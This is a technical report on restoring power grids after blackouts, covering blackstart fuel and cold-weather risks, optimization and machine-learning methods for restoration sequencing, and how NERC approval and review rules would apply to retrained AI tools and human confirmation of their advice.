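A reading of 500 amperes corresponds to about 199 MVA on a 230-kilovolt line and about 120 MVA on a 138-kilovolt line. An operator who attributes the reading to the wrong line would be off by about 80 MVA, which is a large error in a small island.

The organizations might also keep their islands apart for longer if a cyberattack might have disabled their computers and nobody was sure it was over. They would give up the shared reserves that make a larger island safer, but a second attack would be less likely to black out everything they had restored.

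Most of the eight utilities had never included a loss of SCADA in a restoration drill. The few that had learned, for example, that crews needed substation checklists, better forms for meter readings and, in some places, security escorts. FERC recommended that all utilities practice restoration without SCADA and review their backup communications, staffing, substation power and offline analysis tools.

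These recommendations were voluntary, and EOP-005-3 still does not list the loss of SCADA as a training topic. R9 is little help because it covers only "field switching personnel", which probably excludes a line worker sent to a substation just to read meters.

### Cold weather and backup fuel

During Winter Storm Elliott, more than 150 generating units designated for blackstart service had outages. These units had a total capacity of about 19,000 megawatts, and about three-quarters of them burned natural gas.

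The 2023 Texas study found that ERCOT relied heavily on gas to restart its grid, although most gas production and processing in the state needs grid power. Many blackstart units keep oil on site as a backup, but one could switch to oil only after starting on gas. FERC recommended testing whether units can start on backup fuel alone, developing a joint restoration plan with the gas industry, using stored gas, and reviewing whether blackstart plants should get gas ahead of other customers. ERCOT said it would begin requiring tests of starting on backup fuel.

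NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) extended the Texas study to the rest of the continental United States. All 11 reliability coordinators there had read the earlier study, and some had changed their tests or plans. But only a few owners of dual-fuel units had tested a start on the backup fuel. Of 79 companies that answered, 42 percent lacked firm contracts for gas supply or delivery. Only three coordinators set a minimum for backup fuel.

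NERC also found no sign that restoration simulations included extreme cold. Freeze protection that depends on electric heaters would lose power in a blackout, so one plant owner may have been too optimistic in thinking the simulations could leave out cold because its protection would already be in place. NERC found no clear criteria in restoration plans for how long a unit can sit idle in freezing temperatures before it needs extra protection to start.

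Two of the study's nine recommendations, neither mandatory, are for utilities to consider regular start tests on backup fuel, in cold weather if possible, and to add extreme cold to their simulator training.

### Drills for load shedding

EOP-011-4 does not require drills, but operators in MRO's region practice manual load shedding, and ERCOT did so before any law required it. ERCOT's restoration simulation also covers adding and shedding load, though ERCOT told FERC that separate training on automatic load shedding during a restoration would help.

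Since 2021, Texas has required summer and winter exercises involving the companies that generate and deliver power in ERCOT's area. The exercises may be simulations or tabletop discussions.

A tabletop discussion can show whether a utility knows its share of a load cut and whom to call, but not how long its staff would need to reconnect circuits by hand, as Duke Energy's staff had to in 2022. A utility could time that work in a simulator without disconnecting any customers.

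## Optimization and machine learning for restoration sequences

Engineers who write a restoration plan have to choose which plant to start first, which lines will carry power to it, and when to reconnect customers. Nine plants can start in 362,880 orders, and each order can use many routes. Since the 1980s, researchers have been building software to search these choices.

### Two plants and 12 megawatts

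Suppose a blackstart unit can spare 12 megawatts for two steam plants that are waiting to restart:

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed to start | 10 MW | 6 MW |
| Time from first power to first output | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Rise in output after that | 2 MW per minute | 1 MW per minute |
| Full output | 240 MW | 60 MW |

Together the plants need 16 megawatts to start, 4 more than are available, so one has to wait until the other produces the difference. Plant B can start after 62 minutes if A goes first, and A can start after 34 minutes if B goes first.

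Over six hours, the two plants produce 1,198 megawatt-hours if A starts first and 1,124 if B does. A is four times as large, so delaying it loses more output. But over the first two hours, starting B first produces slightly more, 71 megawatt-hours against 67. An engineer can therefore change which plant the program puts first by changing the period it optimizes over.

Plants may also have deadlines, since steam units cool while they wait. The table shows the output over six hours if a plant that misses its deadline stays off:

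| Deadline for receiving power | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,198 MWh | 1,124 MWh |
| B within 45 minutes | 960 MWh | 1,124 MWh |
| A within 30 minutes | 1,198 MWh | 300 MWh |
| Both of these | 960 MWh | 300 MWh |

With both deadlines, no order saves both plants, and the best choice is to give up B.

### The problem in mathematical form

A program can describe a restoration plan with variables that equal 0 or 1. Let u(i,t) be 1 if element i is energized at time step t, and 0 if it is not. An element can be a generator, a line, a load or a bus. If the aim is to serve as much energy as possible, the program must

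maximize Σ P(d) × u(d,t) × Δt, added up over all loads d and all steps t

where P(d) is the size of load d in megawatts and Δt is the length of a step. In simplified form, the main constraints are:

| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence | u(i,t) ≥ u(i,t−1) | An element that is on stays on |
| Connectivity | u(line,t) ≤ u(bus a,t−1) + u(bus b,t−1) | A line needs a live bus at one end |
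| Start-up power | Σ output ≥ Σ start-up power + Σ connected load | Running plants must supply those that are starting |
| Time window | earliest ≤ start time ≤ latest | Each plant must start when it is able to |
| Voltage | Σ Q(line) × u(line,t) ≤ reactive power that can be absorbed | Q(line) is what each live line produces |
| Frequency | load added at step t ≤ 5% of capacity on line | The rule of thumb that PJM teaches |

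The start time is a sum of the same variables. If a plant's variable is 0 for six steps and 1 from then on, the plant starts in step seven.

Researchers choose different objectives. *Data-driven Modeling of Linearizable Power Flow for Large-scale Grid Topology Optimization* (2024) maximizes the energy that customers receive while a fixed number of damaged lines return to service in each period. *Optimal Generator Start-Up Strategy for Bulk Power System Restoration* (Sun, Liu and Zhang, 2011) maximizes the generating capability that becomes available, minus the power needed to start it. Other programs give each element a weight, usually with generators far above loads, so the people who set the weights decide how long a load such as a hospital may have to wait while power plants are restored.

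### How a solver finds the best plan

A problem of this kind is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). It is "linear" because its formulas only add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers. It is "mixed-integer" because some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1, while others, such as a plant's output, can take any value in a range.

The solver begins by ignoring the whole-number rule. In the example, it could use 10 megawatts to start plant A and the remaining 2 to start a third of plant B. Nobody can start a third of a plant, but no real plan can beat the best fractional one, so the result sets a limit. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one in which B starts now and one in which it waits, and solves each. It keeps splitting, and drops any branch that cannot beat the best real plan found so far. When no branches remain, the solver has proved that its plan is the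 best. If someone stops it early, it can still report the most by which an undiscovered plan could be better, such as 2 percent.

Much of the physics of a grid is not linear, so researchers have to rewrite it in linear form. Some of these rewrites are exact. For example, researchers replace the product of two on/off variables, u and v, with a third, y, that must satisfy y ≤ u, y ≤ v and y ≥ u + v − 1. These conditions force y to be 1 when u and v are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

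Voltage is harder to model. Many programs use the "DC power flow" approximation, which treats every voltage as normal and leaves out reactive power, so they cannot predict dangerously high voltage on a long, lightly loaded cranking path. The solver proves that a plan is optimal only for this simplified grid, and the plan may be impossible to carry out on the real one.

### From expert systems to planning software

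The first restoration programs were mostly expert systems, which apply rules collected from experienced operators. Researchers built them through the 1980s and 1990s for transmission and distribution grids. Sun and colleagues write that these programs needed special software and that large sets of rules were hard to maintain. A new line or a retired plant could make an old rule wrong. According to *Advanced techniques of power system restoration* (2020), the specialized software made restoration time-consuming for operators.

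Sun and colleagues formulated the problem of ordering generator starts as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Their program took 37.2 seconds to find an order for American Electric Power's system after a hypothetical total blackout. It took 1.32 seconds for four generators that Entergy's western region lost in a 2005 outage.

They tested the program on the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard ten-generator model based on New England's grid. The initial plan did not account for the time needed to energize lines, so it started two generators immediately, before any live line reached them. The researchers added that time and solved the problem again, and they had to update the start order three times before the plan worked. They also caution that adding constraints from other parts of the restoration would compromise the guarantee of finding the best overall plan.

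The best-known planning tools in North America come from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund. Its System Restoration Navigator looks for the best path from a blackstart unit to another plant or a critical load. A companion tool, Optimal Blackstart Capability, helps planners decide where new blackstart units would be most useful.

The Navigator calculates conditions after each step has settled. In *Online Decision Support Framework for Power System Restoration*, Cordova, Hooshyar and colleagues (2021) ran one of its plans, with 12 steps on the 39-bus system, in a simulator that also reproduces the first moments after each switch closes. Energizing one 345-kilovolt line pushed the voltage at its far end above 400 kilovolts. Starting the next plant's motors kept the blackstart unit's voltage well away from normal for about seven seconds. In a real restoration,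 either voltage deviation could trip a relay.

This simulator was meant as a step toward using the Navigator during a blackout, but the link between the two was incomplete. A person had to enter the equipment outages in the Navigator, and the simulator could not yet send a failed plan back to the Navigator for replacement.

Utilities still seem to use these tools mainly for planning. In 2011, Sun and colleagues wrote that practically no restoration tool was in wide use in transmission control rooms. EPRI's 2025 research program description, *PS39A*, presents the Navigator as a tool primarily for restoration planners. EPRI also sells studies that use the Navigator. In 2021, it offered to evaluate the blackstart units and cranking paths in two islands or zones over 8 to 12 months for $125,000, according to its *Utility-Specific Blackstart and Restoration Strategies and Evaluation*.

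Adoption of AI is also at an early stage. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025), an EPRI presentation, describes the energy industry as having good ideas but generally low maturity and adoption. Grid companies do take part in the research. Carlak and Kayar (2026), one of whom works for Türkiye's transmission company, used a genetic algorithm in *Optimal Restoration of the Power System in case of Black Start*. The algorithm repeatedly combines and alters its better plans. They consider it suitable for real-time tools, but they too tested it on the 39-bus system.

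### How large a block of load can be

The 5 percent rule takes no account of how quickly the generators respond. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose an island with capacity S and inertia constant H picks up P megawatts, and its generators then raise their output by a steady R megawatts per second. The gap closes after P ÷ R seconds, when frequency is at its lowest. By then it has fallen by

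f₀ × P² ÷ (4 × H × S × R)

In an island with 100 megawatts of capacity and an inertia constant (H) of 3 seconds, the rule allows operators to pick up at most a 5-megawatt block of load. Picking up that block lowers frequency by 1.25 hertz if output rises by 1 megawatt per second, but by only 0.25 hertz if output rises by 5 megawatts per second. The rule may therefore be too loose for islands where output rises slowly and stricter than necessary where it rises quickly.

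*Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (Zou, Nikzad and colleagues, 2026) puts a more detailed version of this calculation into an MILP. The nadir is the lowest point that frequency reaches. The formula includes turbine delays and the support that batteries can give.

The limit on safe block size is nonlinear because it depends on which generators are running, and the program is choosing those at the same time. The researchers avoid this by calculating the limits from the generators already committed. They solve the MILP, keep only the first step of the plan, update the limits and solve again. The whole sequence may not be optimal, even though each solution can be optimal for its own limits.

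They tested the method on a modified IEEE 9-bus system, which has three generators, with load blocks of 3 to 16 megawatts and an action every two minutes:

- Without any frequency limit, the plan was the fastest but frequency fell by more than 3 hertz.
- With the 5 percent rule, it still fell by as much as 2 hertz.
- With their own limit of 1 hertz, it stayed within the limit and restoration took 94 minutes.
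- With a 10-megawatt battery as well, restoration took 50 minutes, although frequency sometimes dipped slightly below the limit.

The battery saved 44 minutes because the program could discharge it just as a large block came on. More detailed simulations in PSS/E, a widely used commercial software package, gave results consistent with the simpler model's.

The result for the 5 percent rule is a good reason to check the rule against a utility's own generators. The test grid was small and had steam-turbine controls, so the result does not show that the rule usually fails by this much. The 1-hertz limit is also generous, because it lets frequency fall to 59 hertz, below the first setting of typical underfrequency relays. PJM aims to keep frequency above 59.75 hertz during restoration. By the simple formula, reducing the allowed dip to 0.25 hertz would halve the largest load block, and restoration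 would take longer.

Zou and colleagues do not report how long their program takes to run, and they leave voltage limits and multiple islands for later work. *Coordinated restoration of transmission and distribution systems* handles frequency differently. Its program fixes the transmission paths before deciding which loads to restore, with updates as wind and solar output change. Fixing the paths first makes the problem easier to solve but can rule out a slower path that would have let customers be reconnected sooner.

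### More places to start from

Batteries and fuel cells can also act as blackstart units. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Black Start Strategy for Hydrogen-integrated Renewable Grids with Energy Storage Systems*, added either two batteries or two fuel cells to the 39-bus system, which otherwise had one blackstart generator. The average start time of the other nine generators fell from 182 minutes to 100 with fuel cells and 102 with batteries. One generator, however, started an hour later than before because the program optimized the whole system.

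Most of the improvement came from having more places to start, and the size of the new units mattered less. When the researchers cut the fuel cells' capacity from 50 megawatts to 5, the average was 115.5 minutes, and about four-fifths of the gain remained.

That figure is probably too optimistic for a real grid, because the model's constraints include no voltage limits. Ten miles of 345-kilovolt overhead line produce about 8 megavars of reactive power, by PJM's typical figures, and a 5-megawatt fuel cell probably couldn't absorb that by itself. The constraints also include no frequency limit.

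The team also ran the model on a 123-bus network that represents Texas, with 138 large thermal plants. The program used only 75 of the 255 lines and other branches to reach every plant. A planner could use this result to decide which lines to inspect and which substations to give extra battery power, even if operators never follow the program's exact order.

Battery charge also affects start times. With smaller batteries, the average start time was about 104 minutes when they were at least half full, but 115.5 minutes when they were at 10 percent. A utility that relies on batteries for a restart therefore has to keep some of their energy unsold, even on the evenings when it is most valuable.

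### What learned programs have done

There is still little research on using machine learning to restore transmission grids. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) found that work on restoration with built-in safety limits remained limited. *Safe RL Power Grid restoration* (2025) applies reinforcement learning with such limits to a 110-kilovolt network, where the program must coordinate switching, generator starts and loads. The paper's premise is that closing one breaker out of sequence can endanger the whole system.

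Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Partitioning Method for Power System Parallel Restoration*, trained a program for an earlier step, dividing a dead grid into islands that operators can restore at the same time. The program removes lines one at a time until each island has its own blackstart unit, enough generation for its load, and about as many buses as the others. The researchers rewarded it for high "modularity", a measure of how many lines lie inside islands compared with the number expected by chance.

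After about 5,000 practice runs on the 39-bus system, the program settled on cutting four lines, which left islands of 14, 13 and 12 buses. Li and colleagues report a modularity of 0.664, higher than that of two earlier methods. But applying their formula to these islands and the network's 46 lines gives about 0.58, so the reported advantage may come from a difference in how they calculated the score.

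The test is also too small to show that learning is necessary. There are 163,185 ways to cut four of 46 lines, and an ordinary computer can check them all. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training slows on larger grids and that uncertain renewable output makes the method less accurate. They also assume the blackout damaged no lines. In one of their islands, generating capacity exceeds normal load by only 7 percent, which leaves little room for cold load pickup.

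Learned programs have a clearer advantage in speed. In *Flow-Aware GNN for Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Substation Breaker Optimization*, Meng, Haider and van Hentenryck (2025) trained graph neural networks, which process a grid as a set of connected points, to choose breaker positions that let more power flow between regions. The networks cut the calculation from hours to milliseconds. Unlike restoration, though, this task involves a live grid, where a wrong answer can usually be corrected before anyone loses power.

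More of the work concerns distribution grids, which are smaller and easier to model. *Dual-Head Physics-Informed Graph Decision Transformer for Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes a program that was trained only on constant loads and then tested on changing ones on a 240-node network in Iowa. It found the best restoration in all 50 trials. It also found a new plan after a switch failure cut off one of the power sources. These are good results, but in the switch-failure tests the program restored only about 1.6 megawatts, far less than one of the blocks in Zou and colleagues' test.

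Researchers have also tried language models on distribution grids. *FLARE* (2026) tested language-model agents that must work from incomplete or faulty readings to restore a local circuit after others have isolated the fault. The agents often made effective decisions but were less reliable in difficult cases. The tests did not model relays, and trials with utility data and human operators are still to come. In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), language models propose plans, and conventional software checks the power flows. There appears to be no comparable published test of a language model restarting a transmission grid.

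### What the models leave out

Most restoration programs assume every switch works. The 12-step plan that Cordova and colleagues tested energizes eight lines or transformers, with a breaker at each end. If each of the 16 breakers has a 99 percent chance of closing, the chance that all 16 close is about 85 percent. A path with fewer breakers could be the better choice even if it takes ten minutes longer, but a program that minimizes only time would not select it.

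The permanence constraint also means that the program never models a restored line tripping again, as three did in Michigan in 2003.

A solver cannot start without data on which equipment is working. In a blackout, operators may have to get that information by telephone. EPRI's 2025 research program includes software that would identify which parts of a grid have usable readings. That would help, but a solver could still plan a path through a line that nobody knows is broken.

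In Zou and colleagues' test, the program can energize a line, a load and a generator every two minutes, but a crew may need 40 minutes to reach a substation that has lost its communications. Some researchers schedule repair crews together with switching. This makes the problem larger, and they still have to guess how long each job will take.

Engineers set relays for a strong grid. EPRI warns that during a restoration some relays may trip when they should not or fail to trip when they should. *Transmission Protection Analysis Tools User Group* (2025) describes a separate EPRI tool for checking relays along a cranking path. A planner who uses only the Navigator could therefore choose a path that the relays will interrupt.

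**Cold load.** Zou and colleagues give every block of load a fixed size. In the simple formula, the dip in frequency grows with the square of the block, so a block that comes back at twice its expected size would turn a planned dip of 0.5 hertz into one of 2 hertz. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that the usual curves for cold load pickup have limited accuracy because they ignore uncertainty. EPRI planned to add cold load pickup to its tools in 2025. Until a program has good estimates, planners can protect themselves by using smaller blocks, but this gives up some of the time that optimization was supposed to save.

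Operators would have to deal with all of these problems during a restoration. Kevin Stamber, who led a project at Sandia National Laboratories to optimize black starts, told Sandia Lab News that the operator "still has to work that restoration solution against the grid" and see how it reacts.

### Optimization and learning compared

| | Optimization | Learned programs |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Can prove that a plan is the best within its model | None, unless other software checks the plan |
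| Speed | Seconds to hours | Long training, then milliseconds |
| New conditions | Engineers change the data and solve again | Depends on whether training covered similar cases |

For a control room, the guarantee probably matters more than the speed. Operators take several minutes over each step, so waiting 37 seconds for a new plan would hardly delay them. Speed matters more to planners, because solving 10,000 different blackouts at 37 seconds each would take more than four days on one computer, while a program that needs ten milliseconds would finish in under two minutes. A utility could use a learned program to find the blackouts its plan handles worst, then study those with slower, more accurate software.

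The two methods also fail differently. If a line breaks, an engineer can set its variable to 0 and solve again. The solver will find another plan or report that none satisfies every limit. That report is accurate but not much help to an operator who must act. Engineers can allow small violations at a penalty, and the solver will then show which limit must be violated.

A learned program always produces an answer, even in situations where it has learned nothing useful. *Outage Detection in Self-Healing Smart Grids Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes constraint violations and poor results on networks of other sizes to most such programs ignoring how the grid is connected. Graph neural networks address part of this problem, but there is still a lack of real blackouts to test on, so a program may have learned patterns specific to its simulator.

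Combining the methods looks more promising than choosing between them. In *Data-driven Modeling of Linearizable Power Flow for Large-scale Grid Topology Optimization*, a learned model supplies a better approximation of the power flows, and a conventional solver still determines the order of the lines. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), an MILP computes a plan for bringing a damaged grid's sensors back, and a language model answers operators' questions about it, such as which zone still needs work. The language model cannot change the solver's decision, but it can give a clear and convincing explanation of a bad plan if the solver started with the wrong breaker positions.

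## Placing an algorithm inside a reviewed or approved plan

NERC wrote its three standards with documents, equipment and people in mind, and none of them mentions optimization or machine learning. A utility that wants to use such a tool has to work out how the rules apply to it, and the answer depends on what the tool does. It could:

- help engineers design the restoration plan, long before any blackout;
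- calculate hundreds of restoration sequences in advance, for operators to look up;
- recommend the next step during an emergency, for an operator to accept or reject;
- switch breakers itself, without waiting for anyone to confirm.

There appears to be no ruling from NERC or FERC on any of these uses, so the answers below are interpretations of the text.

### Four uses, tested against the text

An algorithm is easiest to use offline, when engineers are designing the restoration plan. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* specifies what the plan must contain and how a utility verifies it, but engineers may write the plan with any software. They usually can't verify it with the same program, because a utility that relies on simulation needs both steady-state and dynamic simulations, and many optimization programs simplify voltage or leave it out.

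Stored sequences probably become part of the plan once the plan directs operators to use them. The utility then has to verify them, and 500 sequences of 12 steps contain 6,000 steps. In NERC's *Comment Report* (2016), which collects industry views on a draft of the standard, PJM complained that some people already read the verification rule as covering every step of a restoration, which could require thousands of simulations. The final standard does not specify how many steps a utility must simulate. The utility must also tell each company in the plan about changes to its role before the plan takes effect. For example, it would have to tell a plant that starts third in most sequences that it starts first in forty of them.

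Real-time recommendations from a program fit the text of NERC's requirements fairly well. NERC requires Operating Processes for restoring loads and reconnecting areas, and these by definition include options to select in real time. A program that ranks those options leaves the selection to the operator. But the plan must also identify the cranking paths, so an operator who follows a recommendation to use a path that isn't in the plan is deviating from it. The operator's right to deviate is clearest when the planned path has failed.

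Software that acts without confirmation is hardest to reconcile with the standards. For manual load shedding, the phrase "operator-controlled" in EOP-011-4 seems to rule it out. EOP-005-3, which covers restoration, has no such phrase, and automatic equipment has helped with restoration before, as when a relay scheme reconnected New York to PJM in 2003. That scheme performed one action under conditions that engineers had set. A program that chose its own order of steps would have trouble as soon as a step required another party to act. Operators must reconnect to neighboring systems under the reliability coordinator's direction, and NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel. A program could therefore close its own utility's breakers but could not order a power plant to raise its output.

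### How a restoration plan gets its approval

Under Requirement R3 of EOP-005-3, the transmission operator reviews its plan every year and submits it to the reliability coordinator on an agreed schedule. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* gives the coordinator 30 days to approve the plan or disapprove it with reasons, based on whether it is compatible with the area's other plans.

Before the approved plan takes effect, the transmission operator must have a paper or electronic copy in both its primary and backup control rooms. The coordinator must keep copies of all its transmission operators' approved plans in both of its own control rooms.

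In the 2016 comments, Texas RE warned that "annually" could let an operator go almost two calendar years between submissions, for instance from January of one year to December of the next. It preferred a limit of 15 months, but NERC kept "annually". The agreed schedule can prevent such a gap if the coordinator insists on it.

Texas RE also wanted NERC to require operators to correct a plan that the coordinator has disapproved. The final text doesn't require this, though an operator without an approved plan is in severe violation, which gives it a strong reason to fix the plan. Alberta's version of NERC's standard is clearer, requiring a utility to resolve the stated problems within an agreed time if the province's system operator disapproves its revised plan. The utility must also submit revisions at least 30 days before a planned change to the grid, which leaves time for the review.

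Between the yearly submissions, Requirement R4 calls for a new approval when a permanent BES modification changes the operator's ability to implement its plan.

### A model that changes every month

Suppose a utility's approved plan directs operators to follow a machine-learning program when choosing the next line to energize or load to reconnect. Engineers retrain the program every month on new simulations. For the same blackout, the March version recommends energizing the line to a steam plant first, while the April version recommends starting with four circuits in a nearby town. Either order could be reasonable, and the written plan has not changed.

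R4 probably does not cover the April version, because retraining a program does not modify the BES. R4's violation levels also mention only BES modifications. In its rationale for the standard, NERC explains that utilities need not resubmit plans for device changes or administrative changes that do not matter for carrying out the plan. A utility could plausibly treat a routine software update the same way.

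Companies pointed out the gap while NERC was drafting the text. A group led by SPP asked what would happen if a revision came from a procedural or organizational change. ACES, commenting with several electric cooperatives, said that changes to information or operational technology could affect an operator's ability to implement its plan, and proposed a 90-day deadline for reporting any change that did. Two months after the comment period closed, NERC's Board adopted the standard with deadlines only for BES modifications. This makes it harder to argue that R4 implicitly covers software.

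R1 may cover the change anyway, because it requires a plan "approved by its Reliability Coordinator". If operators must follow the program, its recommendations are arguably part of the plan, and the coordinator has approved only the March version. In 2016, Salt River Project, an Arizona utility, raised a similar concern that allowing minor changes without approval could cause problems with the requirements that refer to an approved plan.

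If the plan mentions the program only as an aid, engineers can retrain it as often as they like without putting the plan's approval at risk. Utilities therefore have an incentive to describe their tools vaguely or leave them out of the plan, even if operators follow the tools' recommendations nearly every time. The coordinator would then know very little about a tool that could determine the order of a restoration.

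Approving every version would not work well either. A coordinator that took its full 30 days would approve each version at about the time engineers finished the next one. A coordinator with 20 transmission operators in its area would have to check 240 submissions a year instead of 20.

The other intervals in the standards are longer still:

| Check | Usual or maximum interval | Monthly versions in that time |
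|---|---|---|
| Coordinator approves the plan | 1 year | 12 |
| Coordinator asks the operator to join a drill | 2 years | 24 |
| Utility verifies that the plan works | 5 years | 60 |

The word "latest" in NERC's evidence clause on verification supports checking each new version of the model, but only if the model counts as part of the plan.

Drills can also cause problems when the program changes. An operator may have learned in a simulator that the program always starts the steam plant first. When the April version does something else, the operator may reject good advice because it is unfamiliar. The operator may also accept bad advice from the new version because the old one performed well.

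NERC is much stricter about changes to equipment than about changes to software. The company that operates a blackstart unit must report within 24 hours any known change in the unit's capability that affects the restoration plan. The standard has no similar rule for changes to a program that decides when to start the unit.

### How a utility could keep the approval meaningful

A utility could freeze the model. Engineers could retrain it at any time but would install a new version only with a plan that the coordinator had approved. A frozen model gradually becomes out of date, however. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review of possible uses on the Texas grid, says that models need continuous tuning because the grid keeps evolving, sometimes very fast. That matters less for restoration than for forecasting. A new power plant or line that changes how operators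 would restore the grid already requires a new submission under R4, and the utility could update the model at the same time.

The coordinator could also approve limits instead of a particular model. The plan would list the permitted cranking paths, the largest block of load, the voltage range, and the points at which the operator must call the coordinator. Ordinary software would block any recommendation outside those limits. The March and April versions could then both comply, and the coordinator could read the limits and compare them with those in other plans. But a program could stay within every limit and still give bad advice, such as leaving a steam plant without power until it had cooled.

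For that reason, engineers should also compare each new version with the last one. Suppose they run both on 200 simulated blackouts, and the recommendations differ in 30. In 24 of those, only the order of a few load blocks changes. In four, the new version uses a different main cranking path, and in two, restoration takes 40 minutes longer. American Electric Power suggested in 2016 that NERC give examples of substantive changes, such as a new primary cranking path or a significantly longer restoration. By that test, the last six cases are a good reason to submit the new version before using it.

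If only the order of load blocks differed, a short notice would probably be enough. In 2016, Texas RE proposed something similar for minor revisions, under which the coordinator would receive a summary within 45 days but would not have to approve the change. NERC did not adopt the proposal, but a utility and its coordinator could agree to this arrangement themselves.

Freezing the model and approving its limits seems the best arrangement for a first deployment. Operators would drill with the version they would use in a blackout, and the utility would have only one version to verify. The utility could allow more frequent updates later, once it had seen how much each retraining changes the recommendations.

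### Emergency plans get less scrutiny

The process is looser for load shedding tools. Under R3 and R4 of EOP-011-4, the coordinator only reviews an emergency plan, and the transmission operator or balancing authority must address any risks the coordinator finds.

NERC has not always distinguished review from approval. In its 2017 petition on the restoration standards, it calls emergency plans "Reliability Coordinator-reviewed" in one passage and "Reliability Coordinator-approved" in another, though the standard for those plans requires only review.

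EOP-011-4 sets no yearly date for submitting the plan and has no counterpart to the rule on BES modifications. If a utility replaces a fixed list of circuits with a learned program that chooses where to cut load, and its written plan refers only to "load shedding software", the utility could argue that the plan has not changed and that the coordinator has nothing new to review. But the plan must contain provisions for minimizing overlap with critical loads and relay circuits, so the better reading is that changing how the utility selects circuits changes the plan. An auditor might find this reading hard to enforce.

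A load shedding tool would therefore get less outside scrutiny than a restoration tool, although operators would probably use it more often. A coordinator could reduce this imbalance by asking during its review what software each utility uses and how that software has changed.

### Logs, backup rooms and paper

A transmission operator can show that it implemented its restoration plan with logs and voice recordings, which record what people did and said. If an operator closes a breaker at 2:05 p.m. on a model's recommendation, the log may show only the breaker and the time. To judge the decision, an investigator would also need the model's version, the data it received, its recommendation, and anything the operator had learned by telephone. NERC does not ask for these records, so keeping them is up to the utility.

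The utility must keep every restoration plan that has been in effect since its last audit. If the model is part of the plan and audits are three years apart, the utility could have to keep 36 monthly versions and software that can still run them.

The rule on control room copies creates another difficulty, because operators who move to the backup control room during a restoration need the same version of the program there. Otherwise, they could get different advice for the rest of the work. The coordinator would also need a readable description of the program, because a file containing a trained model would be of little use to its operators.

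A plan stored only in software is unavailable when the computers fail. The organizations that told FERC they could restore their grids without SCADA were relying on staff who could follow a plan by hand. Even when the computers work, a live tool may lack the data it needs, because state estimators do not work in a blackout. Stored sequences have an advantage over live tools because a utility can print the most important ones. ERCOT notes that NERC's cybersecurity standards limit its use of cloud services, and that data may need more security and redundancy once operators base critical decisions on it.

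EOP-005-3 doesn't explicitly require a plan that works without software. A coordinator could reasonably make that a condition of approval, although its formal task is to check compatibility.

### When neighbors' tools disagree

Two operators' written plans can be compatible even if the programs they use to carry them out conflict. Suppose two neighboring transmission operators each have a plan that allows them to ask the other for power. Two hours into a blackout, the first operator's program depends on importing 60 megawatts from the second to start a plant, while the second operator's program depends on importing 40 megawatts from the first. The coordinator had no reason to reject either plan, but each operator now gets advice to wait for power that the other does not have.

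This kind of conflict can occur without machine learning. In 2025, MISO's and Entergy's conventional models produced opposite results for the same switching plan. Frequent retraining would make such conflicts harder to find, because two programs whose results matched in March might produce conflicting results in April.

A coordinator can settle a dispute within its own area by issuing an instruction. When two coordinators' plans conflict, the resolution process can take 90 days, and monthly retraining would replace both models three times in that period. Coordinators would probably learn more by running neighbors' programs on the same simulated blackout during their restoration drills than by comparing the plans on paper.

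### What grid organizations advise and what they use

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations that included an industry survey. The paper states that operators should have the final input. This principle would exclude software that acts without confirmation, but a white paper is not enforceable. The principle also leaves a utility to decide how much time and information an operator needs to give meaningful final input.

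PJM described its own AI trials in the same month in a conference paper, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper sets out four lessons from the trials and five needs that a company must address to deploy AI successfully and sustain it. PJM sees enormous potential in AI but does not expect to realize it quickly.

More recent guidance is similar. Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a March presentation for Texas RE, calls AI a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators. In his outline of real-time use, the model makes a prediction from new data, and an operator reviews it before anyone makes a decision. Texas RE rates AI as a moderate risk in its regional assessment. Dziho recommends human review of AI recommendations, explainable models, and clear responsibility for data. He also advises fitting AI into NERC's existing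 standards, which is sensible but does not settle what to do about a retrained model.

The actual uses described in ERCOT's review are far from emergency decisions. ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast, from two hours to a week ahead, how much energy batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. It was also developing a tool to find market price errors, some of which could go unnoticed for more than six months under the existing rules.

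ERCOT suggests that language models could interpret the state of the grid in an emergency and recommend actions such as load shedding. In the same document, it warns that these models lack safety guardrails and training data on power systems, and that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. ERCOT lists restoration after a blackout among possible uses across the industry, but not in the table of applications it is considering for itself.

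According to ERCOT, one reason for the slow adoption is that people find it hard to see how a model reached its answer. ERCOT has high hopes for "explainable" AI. One such method shows which change in the inputs would have led to a different answer. For a restoration tool, the explanation might be "if the line to the dam were out of service, the recommendation would be to start the gas turbine". This would help an operator who has just heard that the line is damaged, but explaining how a model reached its answer does not show that the answer is right.

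The national laboratories are also working on tools for operators. A team led by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) published practical advice on machine learning for the grid and looked forward to a time when utility operators could trust it as a partner. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) uses the name eGridGPT for a generative model intended for the electric grid. There appears to be no public record of a North American control room using a machine-learning program to direct a real restoration.

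### Whether a confirming operator adds much

NERC's white paper and Dziho both rely on a person to review the software's advice. The argument against relying on this is that a program may have compared thousands of sequences, while the operator has perhaps thirty seconds, several ringing phones and no independent calculation. Most of the program's recommendations so far have also been good, so the operator will probably press "confirm" without exercising much judgment, and the utility's log will still name the operator as having approved the action.

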